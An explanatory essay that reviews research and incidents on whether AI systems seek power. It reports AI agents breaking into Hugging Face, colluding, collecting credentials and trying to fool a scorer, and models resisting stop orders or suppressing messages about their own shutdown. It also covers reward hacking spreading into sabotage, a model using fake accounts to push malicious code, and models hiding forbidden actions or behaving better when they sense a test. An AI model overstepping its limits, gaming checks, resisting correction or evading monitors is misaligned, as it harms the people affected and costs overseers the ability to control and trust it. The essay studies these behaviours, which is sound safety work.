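Developers try to prevent this by training models to have values that limit what users can get them to do. Some companies publish documents that describe these values, including OpenAI, which revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

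The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. "Human agency" means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as calling faithfulness to human intent the foundation. OpenAI sets boundaries, application developers direct the model within them, and users direct it subject to both. The new version also includes a principle that the model should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop it, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

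In the January 2026 version of its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to give the highest priority, for now, to not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. Claude may refuse to do something it finds wrong, but may not resist correction by lying, sabotage or escape. The constitution also lists a few things Claude must never do, whatever the argument for them. One is helping any person or group, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate and extreme power over society. Anthropic compares Claude to the soldiers and officials who have stopped coups by refusing to cooperate.

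Without that rule, a model faithful to human intent would be very effective at helping a general carry out a coup. OpenAI's approach therefore depends heavily on its boundaries.

These documents describe the models the companies want, but training may produce something else. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters.

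### A correct reward and a wrong goal

Training rewards a system's behaviour, and several goals can lead to the same behaviour. *Goal misgeneralisation* happens when a system keeps its skills in new circumstances but pursues a goal other than the one its training was meant to teach. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

In one experiment, an agent moved around a simple maze with keys and chests. It earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. During training there were more chests than keys, so an agent that grabbed every key it saw did just as well as one that took only the keys it needed. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with more keys than chests. It still moved about competently, but it went after keys it had no use for, because it had come to value them for themselves.

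The reward in this experiment was correct, since the designers did want the chests opened. The agent mistook a means for an end, as a miser does with money. An AI could come to value power in the same way, with an instrumental goal becoming a final one. If gaining resources or permissions usually came before success in training, a system might learn to want them even when they no longer helped.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about language models from such results. He argues that the examples rely on very simple systems, and that wrong generalisations become rarer and milder as systems grow more capable and train in more varied environments. A second experiment by Langosco and colleagues partly supports him. They trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin after training,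 the agent often ran past it to the end, but this was much rarer if the coin had been moved in even a few per cent of the training levels.

Thorstad also points out that any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake. But a model can understand the intended goal without pursuing it.

### Bad training in one narrow task

Language models can also generalise wrongly, sometimes much further than in the example of the chests and keys. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. None of the examples concerned power, violence or AI.

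The researchers then asked the model open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were about 6% of its answers to a larger and more varied set. In some misaligned answers, the model said that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o hardly ever gave such answers.

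A control experiment suggests why. The researchers trained another copy of the model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that users said they needed it for a computer security class. This copy behaved normally, so the insecure code alone did not cause the effect. The cause was apparently what the code implied about its writer. Someone who secretly gives a beginner dangerous code is probably malicious, and the model seems to have learned the malice along with the code.

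Later experiments have produced the effect with training data that contained no code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous tips for extreme sports. Up to 40% of the resulting models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion weights. A model that small can't take over a country, so a model evidently doesn't need much intelligence to talk of enslaving humanity.

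### Characters from human writing

These results fit a common account of language models, which holds that they learn from human writing to imitate many kinds of characters, including good people, swindlers and the murderous computers of science fiction. On this account, post-training makes a model consistently play one character, a helpful assistant, and training on insecure code makes it play a morally worse one.

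In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for this by comparing a model's internal activity before and after bad training. One pattern of activity had become stronger, and in ordinary text it was most active in quotations from morally dubious characters. Artificially strengthening the pattern in a normal model made the model misbehave, and suppressing it in a badly trained one reduced the misbehaviour. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

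If models learn characters from text, stories about AI takeover might teach them to be the kind of AI that takes over. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varying how much of the text discussed AI systems behaving well or badly. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models more likely to choose misaligned actions. Extra documents about well-behaved AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Later training as an assistant reduced these differences but did not remove them.

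Taking on a character from fiction is the most direct way a model could come to have domination as a final goal, because fiction is full of machines that want to dominate. But playing a character doesn't necessarily give the model that character's goals. A model that talks like a tyrant when asked about ruling the world, then goes back to fixing spreadsheets on the next request, isn't pursuing a goal across varied circumstances. It might become dangerous if it stayed in character through a long task in which it had real tools.

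### Cheating that spreads

The reward itself can also be flawed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that the company trained about ten years earlier to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent learned to keep hitting the same few targets instead of finishing the race. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. Language models do it too, for example by changing a program so that it passes the tests without working properly.

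In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic investigated whether learning to cheat leads a model to worse behavior. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real Anthropic tasks that they knew allowed cheating. At about the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with imaginary criminals and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

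When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. As with the insecure code for a security class, permission changed what the model learned from the same actions, possibly because a model that cheats against the rules learns that it is a rule-breaker.

The experiment shows that this can happen in realistic training, but not how often. The researchers chose tasks they knew were easy to cheat on and made sure the model knew how to cheat. Companies try to find and fix such tasks, though they miss some.

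MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that a model's answers can be a poor guide to its actions. They gave the cheating model standard safety training, which consists mostly of conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so only asking it about its aims would have wrongly suggested that the training had worked.

A model's answers can also suggest a goal that it wouldn't act on. The tiny model that talks of enslaving humanity may not try to do so when it has tools, since only its talk has been tested. A model's claim that it wants power is a good reason to investigate, but a denial is weak evidence that it doesn't. Neither statement can replace observing what the model does when it has something to gain.

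### Whether unintended goals are the default

These experiments show that training can produce unintended goals and tendencies. Some people think it usually will, at least in very capable systems. Carlsmith examined the main argument for this in a later work, *Scheming AIs* (2023). A *schemer*, in Carlsmith's sense, is a system that performs well in training because doing so will help it to gain power later. The argument runs roughly as follows:

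1. A system that understands it is in training, and has some long-term goal, has a reason to perform well whatever that goal is. Good performance protects the goal from further changes and gets the system released.
2. So a great many goals would lead to good performance, and hardly any of them are the one that the developers intended.
3. Training selects systems for good performance.
4. A system that performs well is therefore likely to have an unintended goal.

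Carlsmith doesn't accept the strict version, which treats every such goal as equally likely, but takes a looser one seriously: training seems able to produce a schemer in many ways, so without further information one should think that outcome fairly likely. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for systems that have goals, are sophisticated enough to scheme and are trained with standard methods.

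Belrose and Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Suppose a network has to sort pictures made of ten black or white squares into two groups. There are 1,024 possible pictures. If it trains on 1,000 of them, the other 24 could each go in either group, so the number of rules that fit the training perfectly is

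$$2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216.$$

Only one of these rules is right about all 24 remaining pictures. If we judged by counting rules, we would expect the network to do no better than a coin toss on new pictures. Real networks often do far better, because training makes some rules more likely than others. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't learn anything about which goal a system will have by counting the possible goals.

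A small calculation shows how much depends on what training favours. Suppose 1,000 goals would all lead to perfect performance, and only one is intended. If training is $w$ times as likely to produce the intended goal as any particular one of the others, the chance that a system has the intended goal is

$$\frac{w}{w+999}.$$

With $w = 1$, which the strict argument assumes, this is 0.1%. It rises to about 50% with $w = 1{,}000$ and 99% with $w = 100{,}000$. The result depends on both the number of goals and $w$, and counting goals cannot determine $w$.

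Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that Belrose and Pope count the wrong things. He argued for counting the settings of a network's weights that would produce each behaviour, because training searches among weights. Simple rules correspond to far more settings than complicated ones, so this kind of count correctly predicts that networks learn. This is a fair point about counting in general, but nobody has shown that scheming takes up more of the space of weights than honest good behaviour does, which the argument for schemers would require.

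The experiments support Belrose and Pope's method, because none of the unintended goals looks like a random draw. The agent in the maze valued keys because keys had led to reward, and the model that cheated had learned that cheating earned reward. These goals were still unintended, even though they can be explained. It is more useful to ask what a particular kind of training rewards and where the system might misapply what it learned. The most serious incident so far can be examined this way.

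### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark made from 898 known software flaws, and had left off some of its usual safeguards. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without access to the internet.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and that about 700 later took part in the break-in. An unusually persistent internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

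Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without doing the task. But they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got the answer, and would fail them for cheating. So they tried to learn how the scorer worked in order to fool it, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and used an AI system to sort the reasons the agents gave in their written reasoning. Each agent could have several reasons.

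| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Around 60% of the agents mainly wanted information about the scorer, and roughly 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other attempts. These figures are rough because the investigators did not have time to check closely how the reasons were sorted. Still, the agents' common reasons came from wanting to pass a test, and none was a wish to rule anyone.

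The agents sought power as a means to their goal, although their instructions told them to use only one particular flaw. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and collected access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, in a real system that nobody had designed to demonstrate it.

The simple rule for when an attempt pays, which compares its chance of success with the value of complying, also fits what happened. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to do honestly, so they expected to get nothing by complying, and even a small chance of success made cheating worthwhile. OpenAI's technical report says that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was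 therefore about

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents with hard tasks also worked for longer, which gave them more time to find the message board, so the hopelessness of the tasks may not explain the whole difference.

The agents mostly knew they were doing something they shouldn't. One noted that attacking an outside company was beyond the intended scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is a problem for Thorstad's reassurance, because being able to explain why an action is wrong may do little to stop a model from taking it when it would help complete the task.

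Scruples had some effect. METR describes an agent that asked the others for permission to email the owner of some private data. Another agent vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first one dropped it, although both were using a system that agents had already broken into. A few agents refused to take part, but of the 533 that were active on the message board beforehand, more than 90% joined in. In about 1,300 records, the investigators found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none did.

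OpenAI traces much of this behaviour to training. In one task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. Nobody meant to teach this sort of probing, but it became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Unauthorised communication, also unintended, rose too. The company thinks it began when models generalised from other training in which agents were supposed to work together.

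However, the cheating seems to have led to only limited wider misconduct. METR found that the agents worked hard to fool the automated scorer but only rarely showed interest in deceiving people. This looks more like single-minded pursuit of a passing score than the general malice of the model trained on insecure code. The investigators caution that they relied heavily on AI systems to read the records and could have missed subtler deception.

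OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked the infrastructure around this test. In some cases, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 once the model had the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. The model had the same weights and skills in both conditions. So the model did have a tendency to attack, but not a goal that it pursued in every setting.

The break-in weakens the idea that a modest goal keeps an AI's ambitions modest, though it came nowhere near domination. The agents' goal was only to pass one test, but they kept going for days after they had the answers because they could not be sure the answers would count, and more access might let them find out. In fact, the scorer didn't check how they had got their answers, so they could have passed by submitting them on the first day. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and OpenAI began shutting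 down the test on 19 July, after they had also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems.

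## Whether more capable AI systems seek power more

Nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face break-in ran on a single model, so the incident doesn't show whether more capable models are generally more inclined to seek power. If the goal of domination came with ability, more capable models should seek power more than less capable ones. Researchers have now measured enough models to check whether they do.

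### What a test needs

A test of whether more capable models seek power more has to compare models of different ability and give each one a chance to gain power that the task doesn't require. Every model must be able to take that chance, or a weak model will look well behaved only because it couldn't.

Researchers must also check that their test can detect power-seeking, by trying it on models known to seek power. They also need a way to handle models that behave differently when they recognise a test. The AI Security Institute (AISI) considers it much harder to find out whether a model will misbehave than what it can do.

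Even a perfect test would be hard to interpret, because newer models are usually more capable but companies have also trained them differently. If power-seeking fell from one model to the next, better training might have outweighed the effect of greater ability. If it rose, the cause could be training that rewarded the wrong thing. A fall would still count against the strongest claim, that more capable systems seek power more however they are trained.

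### Seven models as system administrators

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven models in charge of a Linux computer. In each run, a model worked through ten tasks in a single conversation, such as configuring a service or finding the program slowing the machine down. The models didn't need extra power for any task, though it would have been useful. For example, a model that had to create an account for reading log files might also give itself permanent administrator rights.

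The researchers varied the pressure on the models. In one condition they warned a model that they would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70% of the automatic tests. In another they told it that people would review its work for shortcuts. A third condition combined the two messages, and a fourth had neither. Each model did ten runs in each condition, which makes

$$7 \times 4 \times 10 \times 10 = 2{,}800$$

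completed tasks, counting those where the model gave up or failed.

An AI judge flagged power-seeking in 51 of the 2,800 tasks (1.82%). Human reviewers confirmed 40 of these and judged the other 11 harmless. They also read a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge had passed and found no missed cases. The threat of termination didn't make power-seeking more common. The judge flagged 1% of tasks when the threat was the only added message and about 2% in each of the other conditions.

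To check that the judge could detect power-seeking, the researchers told one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to acquire extra privileges, go beyond its assigned tasks and carry on despite signals to stop. The judge flagged all 40 runs. This shows that it catches blatant cases, but not that it would catch subtle ones, because the instructions didn't ask the model to hide what it was doing. The judge was also Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the model was assessing its own behaviour.

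The table gives results for five of the models, starting with the one that completed the most tasks. The power-seeking rates include the correction for false alarms.

| Model | Tasks completed, by condition | Power-seeking | Resistance to an order to stop (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75–81% | 1.03% | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57–75% | 1.54% | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42–44% | 0.78% | 0 |
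| Grok 4 Fast | 31–43% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20–38% | 0.28% | 0.03 |

The apparent rise in power-seeking with ability is based on few cases. Each model did 400 tasks, so GPT-5.2's rate amounts to about six cases and GPT-5 mini's to one. More than half of the confirmed cases came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose rate was 5.56%, and many of those look like confusion. The model could see the names of upcoming tasks, so it guessed what they involved and started on them before anyone had asked. Azarm and colleagues attribute much of this to hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, rather than strategy.

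The last column shows a much larger difference. Partway through a run, the researchers sent the model a security alert telling it to abandon its work. The alert included a code from the model's original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts because it thought an attacker might have stolen the code. GPT-5.2 often asked for a signed message, although there was no system for signing messages. The researchers recorded these responses separately and did not count them as power-seeking.

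It is useful for a system administrator to suspect that messages may be forged, and a weaker model might miss that possibility. But someone who really needed to stop the system would have had as much trouble as if its goal had been to stay in control. Greater ability may therefore make a system harder to correct even if it doesn't give the system a goal of gaining power.

Models also sought power more often on harder tasks. The rate was 8.7% on tasks that took a model 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% on those that took five or fewer. The Hugging Face agents also misbehaved mostly on tasks they could not do honestly. Grok 4 Fast usually gave up on a hard task after four or five turns, which may be why it had no recorded power-seeking. Persistence helps an agent finish difficult work, so developers who train for it may also get more power-seeking. The link isn't inevitable, since Claude Opus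 4.6 was persistent but showed no clear rise in power-seeking on its longer tasks. When it lapsed, it typically went back to repair earlier failures after its pass rate fell below the 70% needed to avoid termination, and it openly said why.

### What makes models misbehave

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) studied why AI models misbehave, using 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 invented workplace situations. They looked for "unsanctioned" behaviour, which means acting without permission in ways that people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message or dismissing a security alert.

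The researchers varied 12 features of each situation independently, with a few exceptions. Six were "strategic", meaning that they should matter to an agent that seeks power as a means to its goals. These included whether the AI had a goal that conflicted with the company's, whether anyone planned to replace it, and whether the forbidden action would work. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant material and instructions about how independently to act. A statistical model then estimated the effect of each feature on the odds of misbehaviour:

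$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = b + c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_{12}.$$

Here $P$ is the chance that the model misbehaves, $b$ is a starting level for that model in that situation, and each $c$ is the contribution of one feature. Because the formula uses odds, a rise from 1% to 2% counts about as much as a rise from 33% to 50%, since both roughly double the odds.

Strategic and non-strategic features were about equally important. Giving a model a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with the company's, had the expected effect in 92% of the cases where it had a clear effect. But whether the forbidden action would succeed made little difference. An agent that seeks power as a means should care a great deal about whether it will succeed, so the result suggests that these models responded more to the drama of the situation than to the consequences of their actions. The researchers caution that the clues about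 success were subtler than those about conflict, and that the models may have missed them.

More capable models were not clearly more or less strategic. The only trend that might fit the theory was their stronger reaction to a conflict of goals, which also has a harmless explanation. The effect was largest in Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, especially when a user asked for an email opposing an urgent purchase. When there was a conflict, the models often asked for clarification instead of sending the email.

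One situation comes close to testing self-preservation directly. An AI assistant chooses which workplace messages a chief executive should see, and one message recommends discontinuing the assistant. The table shows how often Anthropic's models, listed in order of release, and two OpenAI models suppressed that message.

| Model | Suppressed the message | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 of 1,095 | 0% |
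| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 of 876 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 300 of 2,446 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 385 of 1,717 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198 of 3,414 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 326 | 0% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 | 0 of 1,325 | 0% |

Self-preservation rose steeply with ability in Anthropic's models up to Opus 4.1, then fell to zero in a more capable one. OpenAI's models never showed it. Differences in training are the most likely explanation. However, the Claude 4.5 models' outputs often included remarks about being tested, so part of the fall may be due to better behaviour only in tests.

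All these rates are also much higher than one would expect in ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misbehaviour in their first versions of the situations, so they changed them until some appeared. Doing this carelessly can produce false results. For example, if researchers start with a scenario that includes a threat to the AI, adjust it until the AI misbehaves, and then see less misbehaviour without the threat, they may conclude that the threat was the cause. The difference may instead arise because they searched for a version in which the threatened AI did unusually badly. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by testing their changes on random models and random combinations of features.

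### The effect of one instruction

If more capable systems were developing a drive for power, people should find it harder to talk them out of acting on it. Hoscilowicz (2026) tested this in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, using two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3, with 4 billion and 30 billion weights. The models responded to 76 scenarios designed to bring out behaviour such as avoiding shutdown or escaping monitoring. Each prompt ended with a short instruction that either encouraged the model to preserve its ability to act or told it to be transparent and accept being overridden.

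The version of the larger model trained to follow instructions gave power-seeking answers 81.69% of the time with the first ending and 2.82% with the second. The equivalent smaller model gave them 71.83% and 4.23% of the time. The larger model's rate was higher with the first ending and lower with the second, probably because it was better at following instructions. However, the difference between the two models under the restraining instruction amounts to a single scenario, and Hoscilowicz warns against drawing conclusions from differences that small.

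Models without instruction training were harder to restrain. The larger one still gave power-seeking answers in about a quarter of the scenarios when told not to. In this experiment, the training that made a model more useful also made its written answers easier to control, but the models had no tools to carry those answers out. The experiment also had no neutral condition, so it can't show how the models would answer without encouragement or restraint.

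If a single sentence can stop a model from seeking power, anyone who has the model's weights can use a different sentence to make it seek power. Hoscilowicz suggests that if open models became extremely capable and stayed this easy to steer, the main danger might be people misusing them.

### Preferences that change with scale

The best evidence that more capable models seek power more comes from their stated preferences. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked many language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, then checked how well a single scale of values explained each model's choices. Larger models were more consistent, with fewer circular preferences. They were also more opposed to outcomes in which someone changed their values.

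Bostrom's theory that capable agents will protect their goals predicts both results. But a model can have perfectly consistent preferences and place no value on power. Long tasks also give different results from short questions. Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became less consistent the longer they worked.

It's also unclear how closely these choices match behaviour. A model gives up nothing by choosing an answer, and MacDiarmid and colleagues' cheating model behaved well in conversation but misbehaved as an agent. The assistants in *Propensity Inference* provide a partial check, because they had a chance to act. If a growing dislike of being changed determined what models did, Opus 4.5 should have suppressed the message about its own discontinuation at least as often as Opus 4.1, but it did so less often.

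### An incident and its replays

In July 2026 some models attacked real people during a test. AISI had asked them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and some of the usual safeguards off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the person in charge to accept it. AISI says no harm resulted.

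Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21% of its 43 runs, compared with about 1% for the other models combined. Mythos 5 was among the most capable models at the time, so this seems to support a link between ability and misconduct, though later models complicate it.

In October, AISI (2026) reported that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 in simulated replays of the incident. Their outputs also more often included statements that the models were being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the lower attack rate, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

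Test awareness alone could produce a large apparent improvement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models both attack in 20% of the cases where they think the situation is real, and never when they suspect a test. If the older model never suspects one, testers will measure a rate of 20%. If the newer one suspects a test three times in four, they will measure

$$0.25 \times 20\% = 5\%,$$

although the two models would behave identically in the real world.

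But believing that a situation is a test doesn't always restrain a model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often decided without good reason that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. That belief may have made it more willing to attack. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as evidence of a fault even when the model says nothing is real, since a model could use the same excuse outside a test.

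In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's models had moved in the other direction, with GPT-6 Astra making unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In its own tests, OpenAI found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be right, because a model can improve on average while getting worse in one kind of situation. The opposite changes in the two companies' newer models suggest that ability alone doesn't determine how often models attack.

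### Better behaved but more dangerous

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it called the model the best aligned it had released by essentially every measure. In the same document, it said the model probably posed a greater risk from misalignment than any of its earlier models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated that risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

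The company explains this by comparing the model to a mountain guide. An experienced guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire the experienced one for harder climbs in more remote places, and may be in more danger as a result. In numbers, expected harm is how often misconduct happens multiplied by how much harm each case does. If misconduct becomes half as frequent while the harm from each case triples, expected harm becomes

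$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 = 1.5$$

times what it was, so it rises by half. It rises further if people use the better model more. The table uses invented numbers.

| | Tasks | Misconduct per million tasks | Harm per case | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 million | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Newer model, same amount of use | 1 million | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Newer model, twice the use | 2 million | 5 | 3 | 30 |

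If the newer model is used twice as much as the older one and each case of misconduct does three times the harm, its rate of misconduct would have to fall to a sixth of the older model's to keep expected harm from rising. Each case might do more harm partly because Mythos Preview is skilled at hacking. People also supervise a reliable system less closely, so they may take longer to notice when it goes wrong.

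Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents while its staff used the model, nearly all with early versions. Some versions bypassed restrictions to reach resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. One, asked to end a single evaluation, shut down similar evaluations that other people were running. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions did something they seemed to know was forbidden and then tried to hide it. Anthropic found no clear case of this in the final version. It is fairly confident that the models were trying to finish their assigned tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal.

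The company is assessing its own product, but it also reports less favourable results from outside testers. In an Andon Labs business simulation with instructions to maximise profit, an early version of Mythos Preview was substantially more aggressive than two previous Claude models. AISI gave several models research work in which an AI had already begun a sabotage attempt. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did.

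Anthropic's risk assessment separates the chance that a model attempts something harmful from the chance that the attempt succeeds. Greater ability clearly makes success more likely. The evidence from Mythos Preview suggests that training can reduce the chance of an attempt at the same time, though perhaps not by enough to offset the higher chance of success.

### Rare cases and real opportunities

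A clean record in a few hundred tests is compatible with frequent misconduct in wide use. If a model misbehaves with probability $p$ on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no misconduct in $n$ tasks is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible, which is roughly

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Grok 4 Fast had no confirmed cases in 400 tasks, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.75%, or 7,500 cases in a million tasks. The true limit is probably higher, because the tasks came in runs of ten and were not independent.

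The formula also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the situations a model will meet. Anthropic distinguishes models that are misaligned in most situations from models that are misaligned only in a few unusual ones. Its tests are better at finding the first kind, because almost any test could reveal the misalignment. A model that misbehaved only when it found, say, an unguarded copy of its own weights could pass every test that didn't include one. To find the second kind, the company relies more on monitoring real use, where the situations aren't staged.

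Anthropic also suppressed the patterns of internal activity associated with recognising a test, to see how Mythos Preview would behave if it were less aware of being tested. The model became modestly more willing to help with harmful requests, but its levels of deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. This offers some reassurance that the test results are reliable, although the researchers could not be sure that their method would expose a model that behaved well only when it suspected a test.

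Waiting for a good chance to take over requires judgement about when to act. Anthropic tested this by giving Mythos Preview secret side tasks and telling it to attempt only those it was confident of completing unnoticed. On one benchmark, it attempted a single task and succeeded undetected about 35% of the time. On another, the same instruction made it less successful. It was also worse than two earlier models at performing a harmless action at a chosen, very low rate, a skill that a system could use to stay hidden. Anthropic thinks the model was unlikely to be failing on purpose, but couldn't rule this out.

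None of these tests gave a model a realistic chance to take over the world, so they can't distinguish a system that would never try from one that would try only if it was likely to succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says more generally that not observing failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in other settings.

Testers could try to stage such an opportunity, but it would be hard to make it convincing. The model would have to believe that it had access to enough computers, money and people to overcome everyone else, and that nobody had noticed. A model capable of using those resources would probably also be good at checking whether the opportunity was real.
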